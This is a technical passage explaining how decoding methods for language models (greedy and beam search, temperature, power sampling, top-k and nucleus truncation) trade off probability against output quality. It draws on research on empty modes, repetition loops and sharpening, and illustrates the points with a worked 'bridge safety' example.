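According to typicality, the best texts should be about as probable as human writing, and quality should drop when a decoder pushes probability much higher. Some evidence supports this. *A Probability--Quality Trade-off in Aligned Language Models* (2024) cites earlier work which found that the turning point in quality lies near the entropy of human-written text. The perplexities in Holtzman and colleagues' experiment also fit the prediction.

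However, an untypical text isn't necessarily bad. A hundred heads is a strange result, but nothing is wrong with any of the tosses. Similarly, a text with the expected word at every step should be dull but could still be correct. Typicality explains blandness well, but not why a translation system's mode would be an empty string.

### A mode with almost no probability

Eikema and Aziz (2020), in *Is MAP Decoding All You Need?*, argue that we learn little about a translation model from its mode, the single most probable translation, because the mode holds so little of the probability. They trained systems to translate English to and from German, Nepali and Sinhala, and drew 1,000 translations of each source sentence from the model's unaltered distribution. They then added up the probabilities of the distinct translations.

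On sentences held out from the training data, the samples covered an average of 16.4% to 57.8% of the total probability, depending on the language pair. On separate test sets, the average fell to 6.9% to 9.1% for German and to below 1% for Nepali and Sinhala. For many sentences, all 1,000 samples were different, so they did not show any one translation to be the most likely.

Beam search's output was often rare too. It appeared among the 1,000 samples for fewer than half of the sentences in the German test sets and fewer than one in ten in the Nepali and Sinhala sets. Empty translations were also rare. Sampling produced at least one for between 2.8% and 33.3% of test sentences, and for those sentences an average of about 1.2 of the 1,000 samples were empty.

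Eikema and Aziz also compared the samples with human translations. In most cases the samples matched the human translations fairly well in length, vocabulary and word order, while translations from beam search were usually too short. They conclude that researchers had blamed models for faults that came at least partly from searching for the mode, the single most probable output. This is a strong reason not to judge a model by that output.

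Rarity is a weaker explanation of why the most likely output is bad. Beam search's translations were rare, but they scored better than the average sample, with 28.6 against 22.4 on METEOR, which measures overlap with a human translation. So a text can be very improbable and still be good. The most likely output also repeatedly fails in the same few ways, by stopping at once, copying the input or repeating itself. If it were an arbitrary pick from millions of translations, it should usually be decent, like most samples.

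### A little noise in the training data

Yoshida and colleagues explain why those particular failures come out on top. Suppose a task has N good answers, all equally probable. In a small fraction ε of the training examples, one of ten bad answers has replaced the good one. A perfectly trained model reproduces these proportions exactly, so each good answer has a probability of (1 − ε)/N and each bad one has ε/10. A bad answer is the mode whenever

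ε > 10 / (N + 10)

If a short sentence has 20 good translations, this requires noise in more than a third of the examples. But a scientific paper might have 2¹⁰⁰ good abstracts, and then a noise rate of 7.9 × 10⁻³⁰ is enough. One bad example in a trillion would far exceed that rate, although random sampling would almost never return it.

There are many ways to write a good abstract but only one empty string and one exact copy of the input, so either of these bad outputs can be more probable than any single good abstract. Yoshida and colleagues call such outputs low-entropy distractors.

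The opposite kind of noise harms sampling instead. If a model is trained on 100-word stories in which each word has a one-in-ten chance of being misspelled, a sampled story will contain about ten mistakes, and only about one in 38,000 will have none. The most probable story has no mistakes, because the correct spelling of each word is more probable than any error. Searching for the mode can therefore work better or worse than sampling, depending on the kind of noise in the training data.

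If distractors are simply more probable than good texts, excluding them should leave a good text as the most probable. To test this, Yoshida and colleagues searched for the most probable translation of an exact length. For a Chinese headline about a bomb attack in Thailand, the overall mode was empty, with a log probability of −7.91. The most probable four-token translation was "Four people died", at −9.22. The most probable twelve-token translation also mentioned the bombing and the tourist area, at −9.60. When the required length allowed a complete sentence, the results were nearly always fluent and relevant. The same was true of a small GPT-2 model trained on short stories, whose overall mode was empty for 28.7% of prompts.

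This counts against the idea that very probable texts are inherently bad. But exact search was feasible only up to 12 tokens, too short for the kind of loop that GPT-2 produces over 200 tokens. The test therefore provides stronger evidence about empty outputs than about repetition.

For longer outputs, Yoshida and colleagues used an approximate method with LLaMA-7B, a base model that produces several kinds of distractor, including repetitions of the prompt. They trained a classifier to predict whether an unfinished response would end up good, and used its predictions to guide a beam search of width 5. Human raters preferred the guided response in 55.0% of cases and the ordinary one in 30.5%, with ties in the rest. The result is only suggestive. Because they had trained the classifier on general quality scores, it may have steered the search towards better answers as well as away from distractors.

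Experiments on the training data provide more direct evidence. Yoshida and colleagues cite work by Ott and colleagues, who added training examples whose "translation" was a copy of the source sentence. The resulting systems produced more degenerate output when the search was wider. According to Zhang and colleagues, the same researchers also avoided the likelihood trap by training on a much smaller set of carefully checked examples. It is hard to imagine cleaning the huge collections of web text that language models learn from as thoroughly.

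### Errors in what the model has learned

The remaining possibility is that the model gives repetitive text more probability than the training data justify. Holtzman and colleagues' figures allow a rough check. If GPT-2 greatly overestimated the probability of loops, unaltered sampling should produce them more often than people do. But only 0.22% of its sampled passages ended in a loop, compared with 0.28% of human ones. Over 200 tokens, GPT-2 seems to have given loops about the right total probability, even though greedy search produced them in 74% of passages.

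Changing how a model is trained can make it repeat less. In *Straight to the Gradient*, Lin, Han and Joty (2021) trained a model to give extra probability to tokens that had not yet appeared in the text. Their measure of repeated three-word sequences fell from 0.424 to 0.143, compared with 0.037 for human text. But the model became slightly worse at predicting real text, with its perplexity rising from 13.2 to 14.2. The new training rule seems more likely to have traded a little accuracy for less repetition than to have corrected a simple mistake, since correcting a mistake should have improved the predictions.

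Distillation allows a clearer test because the correct probabilities are known. A small "student" model is trained on text written by a larger "teacher", so its target is the teacher's distribution. *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (Pipis, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the student OpenThinker3-1.5B with its teacher, QwQ-32B. With greedy search, the student looped in 30% of its responses and the teacher in 4%. A student that had learned the teacher's distribution perfectly would loop no more than the teacher, so most of the student's loops must come from errors in learning.

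The bridge example can illustrate a mechanism that Pipis and colleagues propose. Suppose a teacher model has written "No, stay off". It then repeats "stay off" with probability 0.4 or gives the reason that applies to this bridge with probability 0.6. Across many bridges, six reasons are equally common. A student model that can't predict which one applies gets the best training score by giving each reason a probability of 0.1. It still gives "stay off" a probability of 0.4, because those words fit every bridge. Greedy search therefore makes the student repeat the warning, even though it makes the teacher give the reason.

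In general, if the easy option, repetition, has probability p and the student can't tell n hard options apart, each hard option gets (1 − p)/n. The student's error is to spread probability too thinly across the hard options. If that leaves repetition as the most likely token, a decoder that takes the top token will always repeat, even though the student is uncertain.

They tested this by training small Transformers on a simple maze in which five paths led away from a central point. In the training examples, the correct move had a probability of 0.7 and going back to the start had 0.3, so a model that learned these probabilities perfectly would never go back under greedy search. But the correct path was hard to learn, and if a model splits the 0.7 equally among the five paths, each gets only 0.14, which is less than the 0.3 for going back. The trained models repeatedly went back to the start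 at low temperature.

### Loops in reasoning models

Reasoning models write out many intermediate steps before answering, which gives them many chances to fall into a loop. Pipis and colleagues tested several open reasoning models on problems from AIME, an American high-school mathematics contest. They generated 20 responses per problem at each of six temperatures from 0 to 1, and counted a response as looping if it contained the same sequence of 30 tokens at least 20 times.

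Every reasoning model tested looped at low temperature. Among Qwen models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, the one with 1.5 billion parameters looped 76% of the time and the one with 32 billion looped 37% of the time. Models usually looped more on harder problems. OpenThinker3-1.5B, for example, looped on 51% of its attempts at the hardest problems and 13% at the easiest. Several ordinary instruction-following models rarely looped, so the problem has not persisted equally in all newer systems. Pipis and colleagues point out that the training text for reasoning models is full of backtracking and restating, which are easy to repeat.

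Two of their examples show different kinds of loop. In one, the small model correctly counted the possible pairings of a set of letters, then kept restating how each pair was formed without getting any further. When the teacher took over from just before the final loop, it made substantial progress, even with greedy search. In the other, the small model made some progress but then made a mistake, reached a contradiction, started again and made the same mistake. Pipis and colleagues link this second kind to decisions where several moves are almost equally good. A small error in the learned probabilities favours one move, the same error recurs whenever a similar decision comes up, and greedy search takes the same move each time.

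Most developers therefore advise users to run reasoning models at a fairly high temperature, according to Pipis and colleagues, who cite the model pages for DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B. Raising the temperature removed most loops in their tests. But the student models still wrote much longer responses than their teacher, because randomness helps a model leave a loop without making it better at finding the next useful step. Pipis and colleagues therefore call temperature a stopgap. Their models had at most 32 billion parameters, so looping rates may be quite different for the largest systems of 2026.

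### Probability and quality in recent work

Later studies mostly agree that the highest probability isn't the best target, though the evidence varies in strength. *Semantic-guided Diverse Decoding for Large Language Model* (2025) tried to separate correct from incorrect answers by accepting only those above a log-probability threshold. Accuracy rose as the threshold approached −2.5, levelled off, and fell above −1.0. The paper concludes that probability is useful for filtering out bad answers but not as something to maximise. The fall above −1.0 is weaker evidence than it looks, because a very strict threshold also rejects many correct answers, which alone would lower accuracy.

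In creative writing, *LLMs Exhibit Significantly Lower Uncertainty in Creative Writing Than Professional Writers* (2026) found that less predictable text tended to receive higher quality scores. The average correlation for human-written passages was 0.07, so predictability accounts for very little of the difference in quality between them. On one set of stories, quality peaked at a middle level of predictability for 79% of the models tested, a pattern much like the curve that Zhang and colleagues found.

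Low perplexity can also mislead researchers who use it to compare models. In *Simple Diffusion Language Models Are More Effective Few-Step Generators Than Reported*, Amin, Yin and Khanna (2026) studied diffusion language models, which fill in many tokens at once instead of writing from left to right. One model's texts had 1.5 to 4.7 times lower perplexity than another's, as measured by two separate language models. Yet an automated judge rated them worse in seven of eight comparisons and no better in the eighth. Amin and colleagues read the texts and found that the lower-perplexity model often repeated whole chunks of sensible sentences.

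## Temperature

Temperature is a number, T, that makes the next-token distribution sharper or flatter before the decoder samples from it. The decoder divides every logit by T and then applies softmax as usual:

p_T(token i) = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Sampling at temperature T has the same effect as raising every probability to the power 1/T and rescaling the results to add up to one. At a temperature of 0.5 the decoder squares the probabilities, and at 2 it takes their square roots. A temperature of 1 leaves them unchanged.

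A temperature (T) below 1 widens the gap between probable and improbable tokens. As T approaches 0, the top token's probability approaches 1 and sampling becomes greedy search. The formula divides by T, so it can't be used when T is 0, and software simply takes the top token. A temperature above 1 flattens the distribution, and as T approaches infinity, all tokens in the vocabulary approach the same probability. Changing the temperature doesn't change how the tokens rank by probability.

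On the bridge question, a temperature of 0.5 squares the first-token probabilities of "No", "Yes" and "Not", giving 0.2025, 0.16 and 0.0225. Dividing each by their sum, 0.385, normalizes them to 0.526, 0.416 and 0.058. The probability of an "unsafe" verdict ("No" or "Not") therefore falls from 0.60 to 0.584.

| Temperature | "No" | "Yes" | "Not" | "Unsafe" in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.397 | 0.374 | 0.229 | 0.626 |
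| 1 | 0.450 | 0.400 | 0.150 | 0.600 |
| 0.5 | 0.526 | 0.416 | 0.058 | 0.584 |
| 0.25 | 0.611 | 0.381 | 0.008 | 0.619 |
| 0.1 | 0.765 | 0.235 | 0.000 | 0.765 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Lowering the temperature at first makes the leading verdict slightly less likely. A temperature of 0.5 squares the probabilities before renormalizing them, which takes most of the probability away from "Not" and gives some of it to "Yes". At lower temperatures, "Not" has almost no probability left, so the lead of "No" over "Yes" decides the outcome. Warnings therefore become rarer between temperatures 1 and 0.5 but more common between 0.5 and 0.1, and testing only one of these ranges would give a misleading trend.

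### Sharpening tokens and sharpening whole texts

A decoder could instead sharpen the probabilities of complete texts. For the bridge question, this means squaring the seven string probabilities and then rescaling them once.

| Reply | Unaltered | Each token squared | Whole text squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each of the three "No" replies | 0.150 | 0.175 | 0.107 |
| Yes, it is | 0.360 | 0.411 | 0.617 |
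| Yes, for now | 0.040 | 0.005 | 0.008 |
| Each of the two "Not" replies | 0.075 | 0.029 | 0.027 |
| "Unsafe" in total | 0.600 | 0.584 | 0.375 |
| "Safe" in total | 0.400 | 0.416 | 0.625 |

Both operations apply the same exponent to the same model, but they favor opposite verdicts, and the disagreement grows with the exponent. If the decoder raises probabilities to the fourth power, sharpening each token gives "unsafe" a probability of 0.619, while sharpening whole texts gives "safe" a probability of 0.914. As the exponent approaches infinity, token-level sharpening becomes greedy search, which begins with "No", while text-level sharpening always returns the most probable text, "Yes, it is".

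Zhang and colleagues proved that adjusting the token-level temperature, even separately at each step, can't always reproduce the effect of applying temperature to complete texts. In their example, the first token is either A or B, each with a probability of 0.5. The complete texts that begin with A have probabilities of 0.1 and 0.4, and those that begin with B have 0.25 each. Every token-level temperature leaves A and B equally probable. But applying a temperature of 0.5 to the complete texts squares their probabilities, which gives A a weight of 0.1² + 0.4² = 0.17 and B a weight of 0.25² + 0.25² = 0.125. After rescaling, A has a probability of 0.576 and B has 0.424.

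Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, explain the difference by the order of two operations. Let α be the exponent, equal to 1/T. Token-level sharpening adds up the probabilities of all texts that begin with a token and then raises the sum to the power α. Text-level sharpening raises each text's probability to the power α and then adds up the results:

token level: weight of a token = (Σ p(text))^α

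text level: weight of a token = Σ p(text)^α

Both sums run over the texts that continue from that token. With an exponent of 2, "No" has the larger weight at the token level, 0.45² = 0.2025 against 0.40² = 0.16 for "Yes". At the text level, "Yes" has the larger weight, 0.36² + 0.04² = 0.1312 against 3 × 0.15² = 0.0675 for "No". Squaring shrinks small probabilities proportionally more than large ones, so text-level sharpening favors tokens with a few highly probable continuations over tokens whose probability is spread across many.

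Ji, Tutunov and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Power Sampling*, turned this into a correction for each token. The text-level weight of a token equals its token-level weight multiplied by a factor that depends only on what can follow it:

ζ(token) = Σ p(continuation | token)^α

In the bridge example, ζ is 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82 for "Yes", 1/3 for "No" and 1/2 for "Not". The factor favors tokens after which one continuation is nearly certain. The two kinds of sharpening agree at the last token, because nothing follows it, but they can differ greatly earlier in the text. *Reasoning with Sampling* (Zhou, Mehrotra and Liu, 2026) shows that the two distributions can be arbitrarily far apart even for texts of two tokens.

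### Drawing from the sharpened texts

Sharpening whole texts exactly by direct calculation would require raising the probability of every possible string to a power and adding up the results, which is infeasible for texts of ordinary length. The selective sampling method that Zhang and colleagues tested avoids this sum by drawing complete texts from the unaltered model and discarding some of them. To square the probabilities, it keeps each text with a chance proportional to its string probability. On the bridge question, it could always keep "Yes, it is", keep "No, it isn't" with a chance of 0.15/0.36 = 0.42, and keep "Yes, for now" with a chance of 0.11. The kept replies then have exactly the probabilities in the last column of the table above.

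For real texts, string probabilities are so small and uneven that the decoder would reject nearly every draw. Zhang and colleagues' cutoff, meant to avoid the likelihood trap, also eased this problem. Because the cutoff excluded the most probable texts, the decoder could scale up the chance of keeping the rest, which raised the acceptance rate by several orders of magnitude.

Karan and Du's method, power sampling, revises a single text instead. It uses the Metropolis-Hastings algorithm, a standard way to sample from a distribution when only the ratios of its probabilities are known:

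1. Write a block of 192 tokens at a low token-level temperature.
2. Pick a random position in the text so far and rewrite everything from there to the end of the block.
3. Compute the ratio of the new version's sharpened probability to the old one's, corrected for how readily the rewriting step produces each version.
4. Accept the new version if the ratio is at least 1, and otherwise accept it with a chance equal to the ratio.
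5. After ten attempts, add another block and start again from step 2.

With enough attempts, the text becomes a fair sample from the sharpened distribution. Ten attempts per block give only an approximation and, by Karan and Du's estimate, multiply the number of generated tokens by 8.84 for a typical mathematics answer.

### Results in mathematics, code and science

Karan and Du used an exponent of 4, which corresponds to a temperature of 0.25. They compared power sampling with ordinary sampling at that temperature and with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that rewards answers an automatic checker accepts. Their GRPO models were trained on mathematics problems. The results for Qwen2.5-7B, a base model with 7 billion parameters, were as follows.

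| Method | MATH500 (competition problems) | HumanEval (programming) | GPQA Diamond (graduate science) | AlpacaEval 2.0 (general requests) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered sampling | 49.8% | 32.9% | 27.8% | 7.05 |
| Low temperature | 62.8% | 52.4% | 30.3% | 5.29 |
| Power sampling | 70.6% | 62.2% | 31.8% | 8.59 |
| GRPO | 74.0% | 56.1% | 35.4% | 7.62 |

The first three columns give the share of correct answers. AlpacaEval gives a length-adjusted win rate (in percent) against responses from GPT-4-turbo, an older model that also acts as the judge.

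Power sampling came close to GRPO in mathematics and beat it in programming without any training. But ordinary low-temperature sampling alone gained 13.0 points on MATH500, compared with 20.8 for power sampling. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a related model specialised in mathematics, the gains were 19.4 and 25.2 points. Karan and Du's most striking margin, 59.8 points over GRPO in programming, came from a third model, Phi-3.5-mini, and is partly due to GRPO training having lowered that model's score from 21.3% to 13.4%.

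Zhou and colleagues reran the comparison on five models, averaging over eight runs for most tests. Power sampling beat low temperature for all five models on MATH500, by 2.2 to 5.1 points, but for only one on GPQA Diamond. On programming with Phi-3.5-mini, its lead was 2.7 points, compared with 14.7 in Karan and Du's results. The advantage of sharpening whole texts seems real in mathematics but smaller than Karan and Du first reported.

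Much of the 2026 work is on reducing the computation the method needs. Ji and colleagues dropped the repeated rewriting and estimated ζ directly. At each decision, their decoder takes the eight most probable candidates, generates eight short continuations of each and measures how probable those continuations are. In the slowest case, Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH500, the time per problem fell from 2.5 minutes to 0.22, and accuracy rose slightly. A model with 32 billion parameters scored 74.8% on MATH500 with this approach, compared with 57.7% with unaltered sampling and 68.2% at low temperature.

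Other methods also rewrite parts of the output but choose where to start instead of picking a position at random. A random position usually falls in the middle of a calculation, where a second attempt changes little. Zhou and colleagues prefer positions where the entropy of the next-token distribution has just jumped. When they rewrote MATH500 solutions from such points, an average of 63% of the final answers in a set of 16 were distinct, compared with 47% from points with the smallest jumps. Their sampler beat the original for all five models on all four tests. In *Sample Where You Struggle*, Guo, Guo and colleagues (2026) skip any block in which entropy stays low throughout. Such blocks made up 56.7% of the blocks in programming answers. Their version ran up to 12.6 times as fast as the original.

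In *Depth-Entropy Guided Sampling for Training-Free LLM Reasoning*, Meng, Xie and Chen (2026) argue that string probability is an incomplete guide on harder problems. They add a bonus for texts on which the model's inner layers stay uncertain for longer before settling on each token. This signal is barely better than chance for judging a single answer, but adding it to power sampling improved accuracy in all twelve combinations of model and test, typically by about 4 points.

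### Why sharpening can help a proof and spoil a story

These results contrast with Zhang and colleagues' finding that human raters liked selective sampling less than any standard method at similar diversity. Besides the difference in task, selective sampling excluded the most probable texts, while power sampling keeps them, and Zhang and colleagues tested only short texts from an older model. So their result doesn't show that text-level sharpening fails in all prose. Still, there are reasons to expect results to differ between the tasks.

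A long calculation fails if any step fails. Suppose a solution has 100 steps, and at each one the model gives the right token a probability of 0.99 and a wrong one 0.01. Sampling at a temperature of 1 gets all 100 right only 37% of the time. At a temperature of 0.5, the right token's probability rises to about 0.9999 at each step, and all 100 are right 99% of the time. This works because the right token is already the more probable one. If the wrong token had a probability of 0.6 and the right one 0.4, the same temperature would raise the wrong token's probability to 0.69.

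Text-level sharpening also favors beginnings after which a few continuations hold most of the probability. Ji and colleagues give an invented example in which a model plans its answer with probability 0.4 and guesses with probability 0.6. Planning gives the right answer 95% of the time and guessing 55%, so the model is right 71% of the time overall. With an exponent of 4, token-level sharpening raises the probability of guessing to 83.5% and accuracy only to about 74%. Text-level sharpening makes planning more common than guessing and raises accuracy to 86%, because nearly all the probability after planning belongs to one answer.

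The same preference can mislead, as in the bridge example, where it favors "safe" only because the warnings are split among more wordings. Text-level sharpening helps if having probability concentrated in a few continuations is a sign of a correct answer. That is plausible in mathematics, where a sound approach often determines the next steps, but the number of ways to phrase a warning is unrelated to whether a bridge is cracked.

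In open-ended prose, text to which a model assigns high probability is often clichéd or repetitive. Readers also judge a story by its wording, whereas a mathematics test checks only the final answer. The AlpacaEval results, which cover general requests such as emails and recommendations, fall between those for stories and mathematics. Low temperature reduced Qwen2.5-7B's score and power sampling raised it, but for Phi-3.5-mini low temperature scored slightly higher than power sampling, at 18.15 to 17.65.

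Even in mathematics, more sharpening isn't always better. Karan and Du got their best results at an exponent of 4, and Ji and colleagues found that 8 was too high. Token-level sharpening also hurt DeepSeek-Math-7B-RL, a model already trained with reinforcement learning. Its MATH500 score fell from 49.2% to 41.2% at a temperature of 0.25, while Ji and colleagues' power sampling raised it to 50.2%. They suggest that reinforcement learning had already sharpened the model's distribution, leaving little for a lower temperature to improve.

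### How much temperature changes the content of answers

In several studies, temperature had little effect on the average content of answers. *GYROval* (2026), a test of the cultural values that models express, found no significant difference between temperature 0 and the developers' recommended settings for any of eleven models. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) compared temperatures 0 and 1 on 1,094 questions about obscure knowledge. The share of questions with complete answers changed by less than half a percentage point for each of four models. In *Expressing Social Emotions* (2026), models rated how strongly people would feel various emotions, and their ratings barely changed between temperatures of 0.2 and 2.0, although the formatting varied more. This is probably because many post-trained models put nearly all the probability on one token, which leaves temperature little to redistribute.

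Other models are much more sensitive. *Temperature Fragility and the Conditional Benefits of Truncation Sampling* (2026) raised the temperature from 0.7 to 1.3 on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice exam. Six of thirteen models lost 17 to 38 percentage points, while the other seven lost at most 10. In *Evaluation of Contextual Understanding in Large Language Models* (2026), most models' answers stayed about as close to the reference answers as the temperature rose from 0 to 1, but the similarity score of Falcon-7B, an older model, fell from 0.60 to 0.47 on one dataset.

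Training seems to account for part of the difference. In *Reliability Under Randomness*, Grover (2025) gave three models short arithmetic problems. Two instruction-tuned models were about as accurate at temperature 1 as with greedy search, while a base model's accuracy fell from 5.8% to 3.8%. This is weak evidence because it comes from only one base model, which solved few of the problems even with greedy search. *Temperature Fragility* allows a closer comparison between Llama-3.1-8B and Hermes-3, which share a base model but had different post-training. Hermes-3 lost half as much accuracy as Llama-3.1-8B.

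Changing the temperature can change individual answers while leaving the average nearly the same. *Validating LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Samples* (2026) used models to imitate survey respondents. Across three temperatures, average scores differed by at most about 0.02 on a scale from 1 to 4. Some imitated respondents' answers changed, though individual scores at different temperatures remained strongly correlated. In *Read the Room Before Your Model Generates* (Kong and Lin, 2026), a model played out 245 social situations in which the characters had goals. The average goal score was 0.78 at temperature 0.7 and 0.77 at 1.0, but moving between mid-range temperatures reversed 16% to 17% of individual outcomes.

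Temperature doesn't cause all of those reversals. If one person asks the bridge question at temperature 1 and another at 0.5, the chance of an "unsafe" verdict differs by 0.016, but they will get opposite verdicts about 48% of the time. Two people who both ask at temperature 1 will disagree just as often. To measure the effect of temperature on individual answers, a study has to compare how often answers differ between temperatures with how often they differ between repeated runs at the same temperature.

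### What temperature fails to correct

Temperature doesn't change the order in which a model ranks tokens, so it can't correct a model that prefers the wrong one. It also can't restore variety precisely. In *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs*, Gu, De and colleagues (2026) asked models to pick a digit from 0 to 9 with equal probability, and repeated the request 1,024 times. Qwen3-8B strongly favored digits such as 7 and 5. The digits failed a statistical test of uniformity at every temperature tried from 0 to 2. Raising the temperature as high as 10 brought the distribution closer to uniform, but it still failed the test, and many answers no longer followed the required format.

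When Qwen3-8B had to answer without reasoning first, it gave one digit 66% of the probability and several others less than 0.01% each. It takes a temperature of about 12.7 to reduce a 6,600-to-1 ratio to 2-to-1. That temperature would also raise the probability of thousands of other tokens, most of which aren't digits. The base version of the model was much closer to uniform, giving each digit between 5% and 13.5%. Gu and colleagues suggest that post-training may greatly increase the bias.

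### Setting the temperature for each prompt or token

No single temperature suits every task, so some methods, including several described by Kong and Lin, adjust it during decoding. Entropy-driven temperature resets the value at each token based on the entropy of the next-token distribution. A method for dialogue chooses one value per prompt, depending on whether the prompt calls for small talk or a fact. Contextual temperature learns a separate value for every token in the vocabulary, so unlike a single shared temperature, it can change how tokens rank by probability. Zhang and colleagues proved that methods using one value per step can't reproduce text-level sharpening, even if the value changes between steps.

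Kong and Lin's method sets the temperature according to the kind of conversation. It reads the model's internal state halfway through the network and places the prompt on five scales, such as rigorous to brainstorming and formal to playful. Kong and Lin set a temperature by hand for each end of each scale, from 0.30 for rigorous to 1.50 for playful, and the method averages these temperatures based on where the prompt falls.

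On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the method scored 30.0% on AlpacaEval, compared with 25.7% for the best fixed temperature and 25.6% for entropy-driven temperature. In the social situations it scored 0.80, against 0.78 for a fixed temperature of 0.7, but the difference was not statistically significant. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, it did significantly worse than greedy search. The type of conversation seems to be a useful guide when a prompt leaves room for different styles, but a poor one when there is a single correct answer.

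### Models that ignore or refuse the setting

Users of some reasoning models can't choose the temperature. According to *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), a study of language models taking a graduate economics exam, Microsoft's documentation for Azure OpenAI lists temperature as unsupported for reasoning models, and OpenAI's interface returns an error if a request sets it. According to DeepSeek's documentation, its reasoning model accepts the setting without an error, but the setting has no effect. In a check in June 2026, two identical requests to DeepSeek's R1 at temperature 0 gave the same correct answer but different derivations.

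Requesting temperature 0 therefore doesn't guarantee greedy output. With such models, a single reply is sampled at a setting the user didn't choose and may differ from the greedy reply. Repeated requests show how often each answer occurs under the service's settings, but these frequencies may differ from the model's unaltered probabilities.

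## Cutting off unlikely words: top-k, nucleus and later rules

A low temperature makes unlikely tokens rarer, but every token keeps some probability. Truncation sets the probabilities of unlikely tokens to zero before each draw and rescales the others to add up to one.

### How small probabilities add up

Sampling from GPT-2's unaltered distribution often produced incoherent text. Holtzman and colleagues blame the "unreliable tail", tens of thousands of tokens that are each improbable but together receive too much probability.

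Suppose that 1% of the probability at every step belongs to tokens that would spoil the text. If 20,000 tokens share it equally, each has a chance of only one in two million. But the decoder avoids all of them with a probability of 0.99 per step, so the chance of at least one bad token in a 200-token text is

1 − 0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.87

The average text would contain two bad tokens. A bad token also becomes part of the text the model uses to compute all later distributions. When GPT-2 continued the news story about unicorns in the Andes by unaltered sampling, it named the animals "Bolivian Cavalleros" and used the invented name again a few sentences later, in a quotation about cosplay.

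### Top-k and nucleus sampling

Top-k sampling keeps the k most probable tokens. Nucleus sampling, also called top-p, keeps the smallest set of top-ranked tokens whose probabilities add up to at least a chosen total, p. If V is the set of tokens kept, the two rules are

top-k: V contains the k most probable tokens

nucleus: V is the smallest set with Σ p(v) ≥ p, summing over the tokens v in V

Both then rescale in the same way. A token x in V gets the probability

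p′(x) = p(x) / Σ p(v)

and every other token gets zero.

A fixed k works poorly because some distributions are flat and others are peaked. In a hypothetical example, a flat distribution gives 100 suitable tokens a probability of 0.0095 each and 500 unsuitable tokens 0.0001 each. A peaked distribution gives a single suitable token 0.95 and divides the remaining 0.05 among the same 500 unsuitable tokens.

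| Rule | Flat case: suitable tokens kept | Peaked case: chance of an unsuitable token |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered sampling | 100 of 100 | 5% |
| Top-k, k = 10 | 10 of 100 | 0.1% |
| Top-k, k = 100 | 100 of 100 | 1.0% |
| Nucleus, p = 0.95 | 100 of 100 | 0% |

With k set to 10, top-k sampling excludes nine-tenths of the good tokens in the flat case. With k set to 100, it admits 99 bad tokens in the peaked case, and rescaling makes each of them slightly more probable. Nucleus sampling adapts, keeping 100 tokens in the flat case and one in the peaked case. Holtzman and colleagues found that the nucleus usually holds between one and a thousand tokens.

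Nucleus sampling works perfectly here only because the suitable tokens hold exactly 95% of the probability in both cases. If the single good token in the peaked case had a probability of 0.94 and the 500 unsuitable ones shared the other 0.06 equally, the rule would add 84 unsuitable tokens to reach 0.95.

### Removing a meaning

On the bridge question, nucleus sampling with p = 0.8 keeps "No" and "Yes", whose probabilities add up to 0.85, and removes "Not". Rescaling gives "No" a probability of 0.45/0.85 = 0.53, so the probability of an "unsafe" verdict falls from 0.60 to 0.53. At the second step, after "Yes", the continuation "it is" already has a probability of 0.90, so the rule removes "for now" and therefore the only "safe" reply that contains a qualification. With p = 0.4, "No" alone reaches the threshold, so an "unsafe" verdict becomes certain.

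Truncation can also eliminate the more probable meaning. Suppose again that one of the three "No" replies begins with "Never". The first-token probabilities are then 0.40 for "Yes", 0.30 for "No" and 0.15 each for "Never" and "Not". The "unsafe" replies still total 0.60. But with p = 0.65 the decoder keeps only "Yes" and "No", and the probability of an "unsafe" reply falls to 0.43. With p = 0.4 it keeps only "Yes", so it always answers that the bridge is safe.

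Two decoders with the same temperature and truncation settings can give different results if they apply them in a different order. In the original bridge example, a temperature of 2 flattens the first-token probabilities to 0.397 for "No", 0.374 for "Yes" and 0.229 for "Not". "No" and "Yes" then add up to only 0.77, so a nucleus of 0.8 also keeps "Not", and the chance of "unsafe" is 0.63. A decoder that truncates first drops "Not" before flattening the rest, and the chance of "unsafe" is 0.51.

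### What a threshold can guarantee

Every rule so far removes all tokens below some probability threshold, which may change from step to step. Finlayson, Koller and colleagues (2023) prove in *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* that a high enough threshold excludes every token that could not occur at that point in real text.

Their argument begins with the opposite error, where a model gives a token too little probability. Suppose the model never gives any token less than 90% of its true probability, and consider a token whose true probability is zero. The true probabilities of all the other tokens add up to 1, so the model must give them at least 0.9 in total. That leaves at most 0.1 for the impossible token, and a decoder that draws only tokens above 0.1 will never pick it. In general, if the model underestimates log probabilities by at most δ, a safe threshold is

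τ ≥ 1 − e^(−δ)

The theorem explains how truncation could work but doesn't supply a usable setting, because the guarantee depends on knowing δ and can require a very strict threshold. At a threshold of 0.1, the decoder would reject all 100 suitable tokens in the flat case and have nothing left to draw. A threshold below 0.0095 would keep them, but would be safe only if the model never underestimated a token's probability by more than about 1%. Without further assumptions, Finlayson and colleagues can derive only a much looser bound. If a model spreads its probability equally over 32,000 tokens, one of them might have a true probability of 1, so the safe threshold would be above 0.9999.

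It also guarantees little about the tokens that are kept. A true probability above zero means only that people sometimes write the token in that position, so the token could still be inappropriate or false. Both "Yes" and "No" would pass on the bridge question. Finlayson and colleagues add that it isn't entirely clear what the "true" distribution of a language is, and they use the distribution behind internet text as a stand-in.

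No threshold can keep a good token while removing a bad one that the model rates higher. Finlayson and colleagues try to address this by using a known source of error. A model computes its logits from a vector much shorter than the vocabulary, so it can't produce every possible distribution. Their experimental method checks whether this limitation could account for all of a token's probability. If the limitation couldn't, the token must have a true probability above zero, and the decoder keeps it even if it is unlikely. In pilot tests the method beat threshold rules on open-ended text, but only at settings close to greedy search.

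### Locally typical sampling and min-p

Locally typical sampling keeps the tokens whose −log p is closest to the entropy of the next-token distribution, adding them in order of closeness until their total probability reaches a chosen value. Finlayson and colleagues note that it sometimes removes the most probable token.

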